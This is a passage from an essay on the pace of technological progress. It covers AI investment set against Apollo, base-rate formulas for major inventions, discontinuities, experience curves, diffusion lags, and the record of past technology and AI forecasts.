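The planned spending for 2026 is about 12 times NASA's peak budget after inflation. As a share of GDP, it is about three times as large. In 2025 alone, the four companies spent more than the whole Apollo programme cost over more than a decade, which was roughly $320 billion in 2026 dollars.

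The two kinds of spending aren't equivalent. Most of the companies' money goes on data centres and chips, but some goes on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of the buildings are outside the United States. NASA paid mainly for designing and building machines that nobody had built before. It would be fairer to compare research spending alone, but AI companies don't publish enough about their research budgets. Even so, the figures are strong evidence that a very large technological project no longer needs a war or government funding. Ruttan had doubted that private firms would be patient enough for such projects, but these firms expect to earn money fairly soon, and they already had large profits to invest.

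Public money paid for much of the earlier research. The US Air Force funded the University of Massachusetts project on which Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Canada supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks when few companies were interested. The National Science Foundation helped pay for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which a neural network easily beat its rivals in 2012. Companies contributed too. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

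Governments supported many of the early ideas in AI, and companies paid to scale them up. This partly reverses the history of penicillin and the jet engine, where governments mainly paid to scale up ideas that already existed. If public research shrinks, the next technology of this kind may lack the early work that AI had, however much private money is available later.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

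Competition with China has revived some Cold War language. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the American government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

So far, rivalry with China has affected American policy more than it has affected who funds AI. In 1962 the federal government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The total, at most $800 million, is about 0.2 per cent of what the four largest investors spent on buildings and equipment that year. The investment boom followed the commercial success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI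 released in November 2022. The companies would still be competing for customers if China had no AI industry.

Rivalry could still speed up progress in other ways, for example by persuading officials to approve power stations and data centres faster. Mokyr thinks competition between nations has generally helped science, and cites the response to Sputnik. He also calls it a knife-edge problem, because the same competition led to war in August 1914, and he warns that tariffs and sanctions could seriously slow progress. AI would become a much closer parallel to the Cold War if governments became its main buyers, which could happen if private investors lost patience before the data centres paid for themselves.

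## How often major inventions appear, and what that implies for forecasts

The arguments about whether progress will speed up mostly rely on a theory of how research works. A forecaster can instead count how often major inventions appeared in the past and assume that they will keep appearing at a similar rate. This requires a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. The base rate is how often the event occurred among those cases.

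### What to count

*Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) contains the best-known list of general-purpose technologies, with 24 entries covering about 11,000 years.

| Period | Technologies on the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1400 | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, wheel, writing, bronze, iron, water wheel | 8 |
| 1400–1699 | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 |
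| 1700s | Steam engine, factory system | 2 |
| 1800s | Railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 |
| 1900s | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| Since 2000 | Nanotechnology | 1 |

The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later set out the criteria for a general purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. Such a technology spreads across the economy, prompts further inventions, starts out crude, keeps improving and has no close substitutes. The last condition excludes the felt-tip pen, which Alexander Field had used as an example to criticise the concept.

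Bekar and colleagues admit that what counts as a general-purpose technology is a matter of degree. Mokyr (2006), in a review of their *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships are on the list when the screw, the lever and the ball bearing are not, and doubted that "factory production" is a technique at all. The list also omits nuclear power, which Ruttan included among his six, and lasers, which Bekar and colleagues themselves think qualify. Some economists accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and perhaps computing.

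The dates when technologies became general-purpose are as uncertain as which technologies belong on the list. Bekar and colleagues write that the computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that there was no obvious moment when it became one. A list from 2005 included nanotechnology largely as a forecast.

They also argue that a general-purpose technology need not disrupt the economy or cause a surge in productivity. Lasers spread through shops, hospitals and observatories without requiring anyone to reorganise much. So someone could be confident that another such technology will appear without expecting faster productivity growth.

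### From a count to a probability

Suppose that n major inventions appeared in the past T years. The chance of at least one more in the next h years is then:

chance = 1 − (T / (T + h))^n

This is easy to remember if you picture n events falling at random within T + h years. Each has a T / (T + h) chance of landing in the first T years, so the chance that all of them do, leaving none for the last h years, is (T / (T + h))^n.

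Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022) derives the formula from three assumptions. The first is that events happen at a constant but unknown rate. The second is that they are independent, so one invention doesn't make the next more or less likely. The third is that before looking at the record, the forecaster has no idea of the rate, not even whether it is nearer one a decade or one a millennium.

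If we knew the rate was exactly r events a year, the chance of no event in h years would be e^(−rh). At six events a century, the chance of at least one in 25 years would be 78 per cent. The formula that allows for uncertainty about the rate gives 74 per cent, because a rate below six a century lowers the chance by more than a rate the same amount above six raises it.

The formula gives the same answer whether time is counted in years, months or days, which avoids a flaw in an older rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade if the forecaster treats each decade as one trial, but 48 per cent if the forecaster treats it as ten yearly trials.

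This method also has a flaw: if there were no past events, it gives no chance of a future one. Sevilla and Erdil correct for this by adding one imaginary event, which they recommend whenever the forecaster fixed the period in advance. The addition changes the estimate a great deal when there are few real events, but little when there are many.

### A worked illustration

The next table applies the formula to six possible counts. These counts illustrate the method and do not measure how inventive the world is.

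| Reference class | Events | Years | Chance of another in 25 years | With one imaginary event added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of 24 | 24 | 11,000 | 5% | 6% |
| Steam, electricity and computing only | 3 | 250 | 25% | 32% |
| Twentieth century | 6 | 100 | 74% | 79% |
| Since 1980, internet | 1 | 45 | 36% | 59% |
| Since 1980, internet and AI | 2 | 45 | 59% | 73% |
| Since 1980, computer, internet and AI | 3 | 45 | 73% | 83% |

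The calculation uses six events for the twentieth century, leaving out lean production, a way of organising factories that Toyota pioneered, because a sceptic might not count it. It treats that century as typical of modern times. Extending the period to 2026 and adding AI as a seventh event gives 72 per cent, which is almost the same.

The technologies in the first row didn't appear at a constant rate. Eight of the 24 appeared in the first 10,000 years or so and sixteen in the last six centuries, so the average over the whole span is far below the rate in any period since the steam engine.

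The dispute over stagnation affects the forecast through the choice of period and of which inventions to count. If the twentieth century is still a fair guide, the forecast is 74 per cent. If progress has slowed and only the internet qualifies since 1980, it is 36 per cent. Someone who can't decide between these views could weight them equally, which gives 55 per cent. Moving the computer to the 1980s, when it reached ordinary offices, and counting AI raises the post-1980 figure to 73 per cent, which no longer shows a slowdown.

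The count since 1980 is also weak evidence that the rate fell. At six events a century, 45 years should bring 2.7 on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about a quarter of the time. People also chose the starting date because they thought little had followed it, which makes the period an unfair sample. And historians tend to recognise recent inventions late, so the count may rise.

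Whether AI counts as a past event affects both the probability and what it refers to. If AI counts, 59 per cent is the chance that something else of that importance will appear by about 2050. If it doesn't, AI could itself be the next event, and studying AI would be a better way to forecast whether it will spread across the economy than counting past inventions.

Inventions are not independent either. Electricity made the computer possible, and the computer made the internet and modern AI possible. If the six twentieth-century inventions came as three linked pairs, there were only three independent events, and the chance of another within 25 years falls from 74 to 49 per cent. Dependence could also raise the estimate, since each new technology may lead to the next. The formula can't show which effect is stronger.

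### Sudden jumps ahead of a trend

Another way to define a major event is as a sudden jump in what a technology can do. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for such jumps by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The team examined 38 measures, including bridge spans, ship sizes and the power of explosives. For each, they extended the earlier trend, either as a straight line or as steady percentage growth, and worked out how many years ahead of it each new record was. If record bridge spans had been growing by 5 metres a year, for example, a bridge 600 metres longer than the last record would be about 120 years ahead.

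AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that put a measure of technology clearly more than a century ahead of its trend. The earliest is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. Three are from the nineteenth century, namely the enormous steamship Great Eastern and the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables. The other six are the Paris Gun (1918), a German cannon that could shell Paris from 75 miles away; the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic (1919); the George Washington Bridge (1931); nuclear weapons (1945); the intercontinental missile (1957); and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones (1987).

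On average, each measure had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or roughly 2.5 per cent over 25 years. If all 38 measures were independent, which they aren't quite, the chance of at least one jump over 25 years would be about 60 per cent. A forecast that some technology will jump is therefore much more likely to be right than a forecast that a particular one will.

Even these rates are probably too high. AI Impacts (2015) found at least one large, clear jump in some 32 per cent of its measures, but it looked mainly at technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and calls its result a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies more or less at random. He found big jumps in 4 to 12 of them (8 to 24 per cent), depending on how strictly he defined a jump. For technologies that ever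 jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1 per cent a year. His classification relied heavily on judgement. For instance, he counted wartime radar as a jump even though it improved through several versions, because those versions followed one another so quickly.

Whether an invention counts as a jump can depend on the measure. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to using cost to dismiss the jump, because what mattered about the bomb was that physics allowed it. That is right for anyone worried about war, but a mining company would reasonably care about cost. The assumed trend also matters. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing by a steady percentage,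 but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating, as the data for British warships suggest.

A technology can be very important without producing a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, because deaths were already falling quickly. Grace estimates that large jumps account for only about 14 per cent of progress on the average measure.

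The dates slightly support the stagnation thesis. If we also include clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, seven of the nine events since 1900 had happened by 1960. If each jump had been equally likely to fall in either half of the period from 1900 to 2020, at least seven of nine would fall in the first half about 9 per cent of the time. Some measures also could not improve much further. For example, once a short message could cross the Atlantic almost instantly, nobody could make it much faster.

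### War years and peace years

If war speeds up invention, major inventions should appear more often in war years than in peace years. The six large jumps since 1900 allow a rough test, but the result depends heavily on which years count as war years.

| Years counted as war, 1900–2020 | Jumps in war years | Jumps in other years | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two world wars | 2 in 10 years | 4 in 110 years | 5.5 |
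| The world wars and ten years after each | 3 in 30 years | 3 in 90 years | 3.0 |
| The world wars and the Cold War | 4 in 54 years | 2 in 66 years | 2.4 |

All three ratios favour war, but the evidence is very thin. Even if war made no difference, there would be about a one in twelve chance of at least two of the six jumps falling in the ten years of world war. Both jumps in the first row were weapons, and AI Impacts chose several measures, such as the power of explosives, on which armies were bound to do well. The V-2 rocket of 1942 was 120 years ahead of the altitude trend but isn't among the ten jumps. Including it would raise the first ratio from 5.5 to about 8.

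Lags make it hard to assign a jump to war or peace. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic seven months after the armistice, in a modified bomber, to win a prize that a newspaper had suspended during the war. The war both delayed the attempt and supplied the aircraft. The 1987 superconductor appeared during the Cold War, but there is little reason to credit the Cold War with it. Gross and Sampat found that wartime research contracts raised patenting for decades. Allowing for lags that long would mean attributing most peacetime inventions since 1945 to one war or another.

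The ten years of world war also provide fewer than ten independent observations, because they belong to only two wars and inventions came in clusters within each. A reliable estimate would require dozens of comparable wars, and there haven't been that many.

A forecast must also weight the effect of war by the chance that one occurs. Suppose another general-purpose technology has a 55 per cent chance of appearing within 25 years in peace and a 75 per cent chance if there is a major war, and that the chance of such a war is 20 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 59 per cent, and ruling out war would lower it by only 4 points. So even if premises 3 and 4 are both true, that war caused the earlier pace and that those causes are gone, they hardly change the forecast unless peacetime invention is much rarer than these figures assume.

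### Davidson's forecast of advanced AI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the same kind of reasoning to forecast one particular technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what that person should believe in 2021.

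Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a forecasting method that treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 failed years, Laplace's rule gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which Davidson considers far too high.

He therefore chose a lower starting chance, 1 in X. In the simplest version of his method, after N failed years, the chance of success within the next h years is:

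chance = h / (X + N + h − 1)

With X at 300, N at 64 and h at 16, the probability is 16/379, or about 4 per cent. It is 9 per cent with X at 100 and 1.5 per cent with X at 1,000. The result depends mostly on the choice of X, and 64 years of failure do little to correct a poor choice.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose X. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, for which he thought a first-year chance of 1 in 300 was conservative and 1 in 50 optimistic. The second class, technologies that transformed work and society, suggested a chance below 1 in 130, assuming there have been two. The third was other technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. If ten of these were transformative, a high chance for each would imply an implausible number of successes within a decade, so he kept the chance below 1 in 100. The last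 class was notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 a year. He thought this class was the least relevant, though it had the best data.

He then replaced calendar years with measures of effort, because AI research was growing much faster than most fields. In one version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by researchers. In another, it is a 1 per cent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

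| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He weighted these versions and allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

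He also considered starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counted equally, the chance by 2036 would fall to about 0.2 per cent. But technology changed very slowly in ancient times, so he gave early years less weight. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as 139 to 220 modern years, depending on whether he based the weights on population, economic growth or technological progress. The same weighting changes the first row of the earlier illustration. The 21 general-purpose technologies since 5000 BC would have appeared over the equivalent of 209 to 290 modern years, raising the chance of another within 25 years from 5 per cent to between 82 and 91 per cent.

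A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because there was never a clear first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson replies that nobody has to believe in literal trials. The formula spreads probability over how much time or effort AGI might need, and he argues that his choice of inputs affects the result much more than the choice of formula. This deals with the logical objection, but the forecast still depends heavily on inputs that he calls highly subjective.

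The simplest version, which counts calendar years, takes little account of what happened from 2021 to 2026. It treats those years as six more failures, so the estimated chance of success in the following year falls from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026. Over the same six years, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance.

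The versions based on effort would have risen instead, because spending grew much faster than Davidson cautiously assumed. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system when he wrote, had cost about $4.6 million to train, and he took $100 million as a conservative figure for 2036. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. AI still falls short of Davidson's definition of AGI, since when Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. But ten years remain until 2036, and 8 per cent now looks much too low. Davidson presented that figure as a starting point to revise as evidence came in.

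### When to set the count aside

Laplace used his rule to work out the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. It had risen every day for some 5,000 years, so he put the odds at 1,826,251 to 1. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that we now know how the sun works, which gives us a much better basis for a forecast than the number of past sunrises.

Once people understand how an invention would work, that understanding can be a better guide to its performance than past trends. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. By the middle of 1939, physicists knew that a chain reaction in uranium could release far more energy than any chemical explosive, so the earlier trend was no longer a guide to how powerful a bomb could be. It was still uncertain whether anyone could build a uranium bomb in time for the war,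 and the record of other large engineering projects remained useful for judging that.

Evidence about a particular technology can also mislead. Physicists took a successful 1957 theory to mean that no material could superconduct at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 they found one that did so at more than 90 degrees. A forecaster who had ignored the theory and relied on the low base rate for jumps would have given such a discovery a small chance, which was more accurate than ruling it out.

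A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence by starting from the base rate and adjusting it. Suppose the base rate gives a 36 per cent chance that a certain kind of invention will appear within 25 years, and a laboratory then builds a working prototype. If such a prototype is three times as likely to be built when the invention will appear in that period as when it won't, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, the chance rises to 85 per cent. A press release would justify a much smaller change, because companies issue them whether or not the product works.

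In mathematics, for example, conjectures have historically been proved at a rate of 1 in 170 a year, which implied that the Riemann hypothesis had less than a 1 per cent chance of being proved in 2026. But AI was improving quickly at mathematics, and this was a good reason to estimate a higher chance, because the historical rate came from mathematicians working without AI.

Evidence of this kind exists only for technologies people are already working on. In 1935 nobody could have judged the prospects of gene editing, because nobody knew what genes were made of. For inventions like that, forecasters have little to go on except a count of past inventions. A forecast based on that count will be too low if AI makes research faster, because the formula assumes a constant rate.

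## Forecasting from technology trends, and how past forecasts did

Forecasters can use a count of past inventions to estimate the chance that something important will appear, but not what it will be or how good it will get. For an existing technology, they can measure how fast it has improved and extend the trend. This has worked well for solar panels and computer chips, but it would have failed badly for airliners, whose speed rose for decades and then stopped rising.

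### Experience curves

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products and call it an experience curve:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly cost falls as cumulative output grows. For solar panels b is about 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a fall of 23 per cent. A panel that costs $100 would cost $77 after one doubling, $59 after two and about $7 after ten.

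Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b for 51 products, including these five.

| Product | b | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.849 | 44% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.680 | 38% |
| Solar panels | 0.380 | 23% |
| Aluminium | 0.206 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 5% |

The 51 products come from earlier studies of experience curves, and researchers rarely publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Way, Ives and colleagues write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive.

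A simpler method, which forecasters call a generalised Moore's law, is to assume that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. For most products the two methods give nearly the same answer, because output has also grown by a steady percentage. The cumulative output of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23 per cent fall in cost per doubling is a fall of about 11 per cent a year. When Lafond and colleagues tested both methods on past data, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate.

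The case for subsidising a new technology depends heavily on why its cost falls. If making more of a product lowers its cost, governments can speed up progress by buying early, as Ruttan thought the armed forces did with semiconductors. If costs fall mainly because of research done elsewhere, early buying achieves much less. The correlation between production and cost can't show which explanation is right, because people also buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. In the American wartime data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed about half of the fall in cost to production experience.

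### Adding a margin of error

An extended trend is of limited use without an estimate of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks are everything else, such as a shortage of materials or a price war. Because each year starts from where the last one ended, a shock is never undone unless a later one happens to cancel it, and the errors accumulate:

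expected squared error after h years = K² × (h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The h inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The h²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With m at 5, the bracket equals 1.2 one year ahead and 100 twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years. With m at 33 instead of 5, the typical error at twenty years is 43 per cent smaller.

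One technology's price record is too short to test such a formula, so Farmer and Lafond pooled the records of 53 technologies. For every possible starting year in each record, they used only the six years of prices up to that point to forecast up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual prices.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Good and bad years tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, with a setting chosen to fit the data, the predicted and actual errors matched well. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years.

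Two features of the data make the test easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, but a forecaster could not have known at the start which ones those would be. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the remaining 53, and many of their records come from a book published in 1972. Much of the test therefore shows that trends lasted during the postwar boom, but gives little evidence of whether they continued after it ended.

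Farmer and Lafond made their solar forecast before the outcome was known. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year, which implies about $0.30 by 2023. The actual figure was roughly $0.23 in the same dollars. Farmer and Lafond also gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, which shows how wide the margin of error is even for a technology known for its steady trend.

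Energy modellers did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none exceeded 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 per cent, and the actual rate to a fall of 80 per cent. Many of the models assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

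### Floors, ceilings and missing trends

In 2022 Way and colleagues, including Farmer, knew of no evidence for cost floors, but in 2026 Baumgärtner and Farmer found one for wind. Their paper, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, splits the cost of each technology into parts. Solar panels and the rest of a solar farm have both become about 12 per cent cheaper each year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. Bigger turbines produce cheaper electricity but are probably harder to put up.

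If those trends continue, wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind to cost about $43 in 2050 and solar about $8. A forecast that extended only wind's total cost would have missed this floor, because the total can fall steadily for years while the part that isn't improving becomes most of it.

Growth in output also has to slow, because at recent rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, leaving no other sources to replace. Slower growth means fewer doublings of output, so on an experience curve solar power would cost $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8.

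Forecasters often describe such growth with an S-curve, but the ceiling where it levels off is hard to predict. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) shows that standard methods tend to underestimate the ceiling, even when the technology has already reached 30 per cent of it. His method draws on 120 past cases and gives a central forecast of 80 trillion kilowatt-hours of solar power a year by 2050, about as much useful energy as the world now consumes. The 90 per cent range runs from 13 to 470 trillion, which would be hard to plan a power grid around.

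None of these methods helps with a technology that doesn't exist yet, because it has no past prices to extend. They also can't predict the year a trend will break. Farmer and Lafond's error margins include the effect of past breaks on the average technology, so they are more useful for making many forecasts than for judging whether one particular trend is about to end.

### How long inventions take to spread

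Many of the technologies people will use in 2050 already exist, because inventions take a long time to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that a technology reached a country an average of 45 years after its invention.

Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so the study's arrival dates are inferred from how use grew. Use rises very fast just after a technology arrives and then more steadily, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country varies widely. An earlier version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average at 47 years and the standard deviation at 39, with more of the variation between technologies than between countries.

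The lag in adopting new technologies has shortened over two centuries. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) reports average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles, dated to 1779, and 110 years for ships, dated to 1788. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 50 years for those invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented since 2000.

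The 15-year figure is probably too low. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a recorded lag of 50 years, so the countries that will adopt it last are missing from the average. But this can't account for the whole decline, since Comin and Hobijn found that lags were already shortening long before the digital era. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

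A country can adopt a technology before most of its people use it. For example, a country with only a few thousand computers counts as having adopted the computer. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries do.

### What a typical country could be using in 2050

The lags imply a latest date of invention for anything that is to reach the average country by 2050.

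| If the average lag is | The technology must exist by |
|---|---|
| 130 years (mechanical spindles) | 1920 |
| 41 years (all 31 technologies) | 2009 |
| 15 years (technologies since 2000) | 2035 |

If a technology takes 41 years to reach the average country, any that arrives by 2050 must have existed by about 2009, as solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and smartphones did. CRISPR gene editing, which dates from 2012, would arrive in 2053, and the transformer, an AI design from 2017, in 2058.

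The transformer is already widely used, so the long lag is wrong for software at least. With the 15-year lag, something invented by 2035 could reach the average country by 2050. Rich countries usually adopt sooner and lags vary widely, so this is a guide to what will be common worldwide, not a limit on what will exist. For example, a new kind of power station first demonstrated in 2045 might matter little in 2050 but be very important by 2070.

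Generative AI spread faster than any technology in these studies. Sam Altman said in October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, that it had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. Personal computers spread more slowly. According to Fink and colleagues, Vietnam took until 1994 to reach the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980.

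The comparison makes AI's spread look somewhat faster than it was. People could use ChatGPT at once because they already had phones and internet connections, which had taken decades to spread. The result also depends on the starting date. AI took five years to reach the public if we count from the transformer, but 64 if we count from the perceptron, an early neural network of 1958. Weekly users may also use AI only for minor tasks, such as finding a recipe. As Furman says, most firms have yet to adopt AI on a large scale, so there seems to be a gap between arrival and intensive use for AI too.

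### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known long-range technology forecast was published in 1967, in the last years of the Moon race. In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on the list from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45 per cent met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

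| Rated best | Rated worst |
|---|---|
| Cheap worldwide communication | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Widespread business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for digging and mining |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, effective missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. Albright explains that falling costs in computing let more people experiment and contribute, which produced further improvements and kept the trend going.

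Whether 45 per cent is a poor score depends on how sure the authors were. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the forecasts. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would accept bets at odds from five to one against to five to one on, which imply chances of 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the main 100 chances above 83 per cent, which makes them badly overconfident. He adds that nobody asked other experts the same questions in 1967, so the score can't be compared with anyone else's, and that some items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, were too vague to judge.

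Forecasters in other periods did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a field were no better than anyone else at predicting its future. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that forecasters expected too much from the factory integration systems of the 1980s and too little from the internet in the 1990s.

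Futurists report better results when they score their own work. On his blog Hinesight, Andy Hines scores an earlier set of forecasts by himself and his colleagues at about 67 per cent, and notes that Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his own. Hines was less pleased after rereading Albright. Some of the gap may come from easier forecasts, but an author who remembers what he meant by a vague sentence is likely to score it generously.

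### Speed and energy in the forecasts of the 1960s

In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argued that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the only field in which they would have expected too little.

Forecasts based on technology trends could be far too high. Airliners' cruising speeds rose by about 5 per cent a year between 1936 and 1958. At that rate, an airliner in 2000 would have flown at about 4,000 knots, seven times the speed of sound. In the early 1970s the American government's nuclear agency expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104.

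Mistaking a burst of military spending for a permanent trend may explain only some of the forecasters' errors. The idea of digging with nuclear explosives came directly from the weapons programme, and the government carried out 27 test explosions before giving up. But lasers, satellites and computers also had military and space funding, and the forecasts about them were among the best on the list. Two of the four worst forecasts were about hibernation, which had no wartime trend to extend. Wise's forecasters were also wrong more than half the time, though most of them wrote before the Second World War.

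A better distinction between the successes and the failures is whether each improvement paid for the next. Smaller transistors were cheaper as well as faster, so civilian customers wanted more of them. Faster airliners burned more fuel and cost more per passenger, so airlines stopped buying faster ones. A forecaster in 1967 could have known this about aircraft, but would have found it much harder to know that transistors would keep shrinking for another half-century.

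### Forecasts of AI

Early AI forecasters were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

Recent forecasters have instead underestimated progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests), about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and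 experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

The Olympiad result overstates the bias a little. When a question asks when something will happen, forecasts that prove too pessimistic can be scored sooner than ones that prove too optimistic, because the event happens earlier. The other three measures were test scores, so this problem doesn't affect them, and AI beat expectations on all three.

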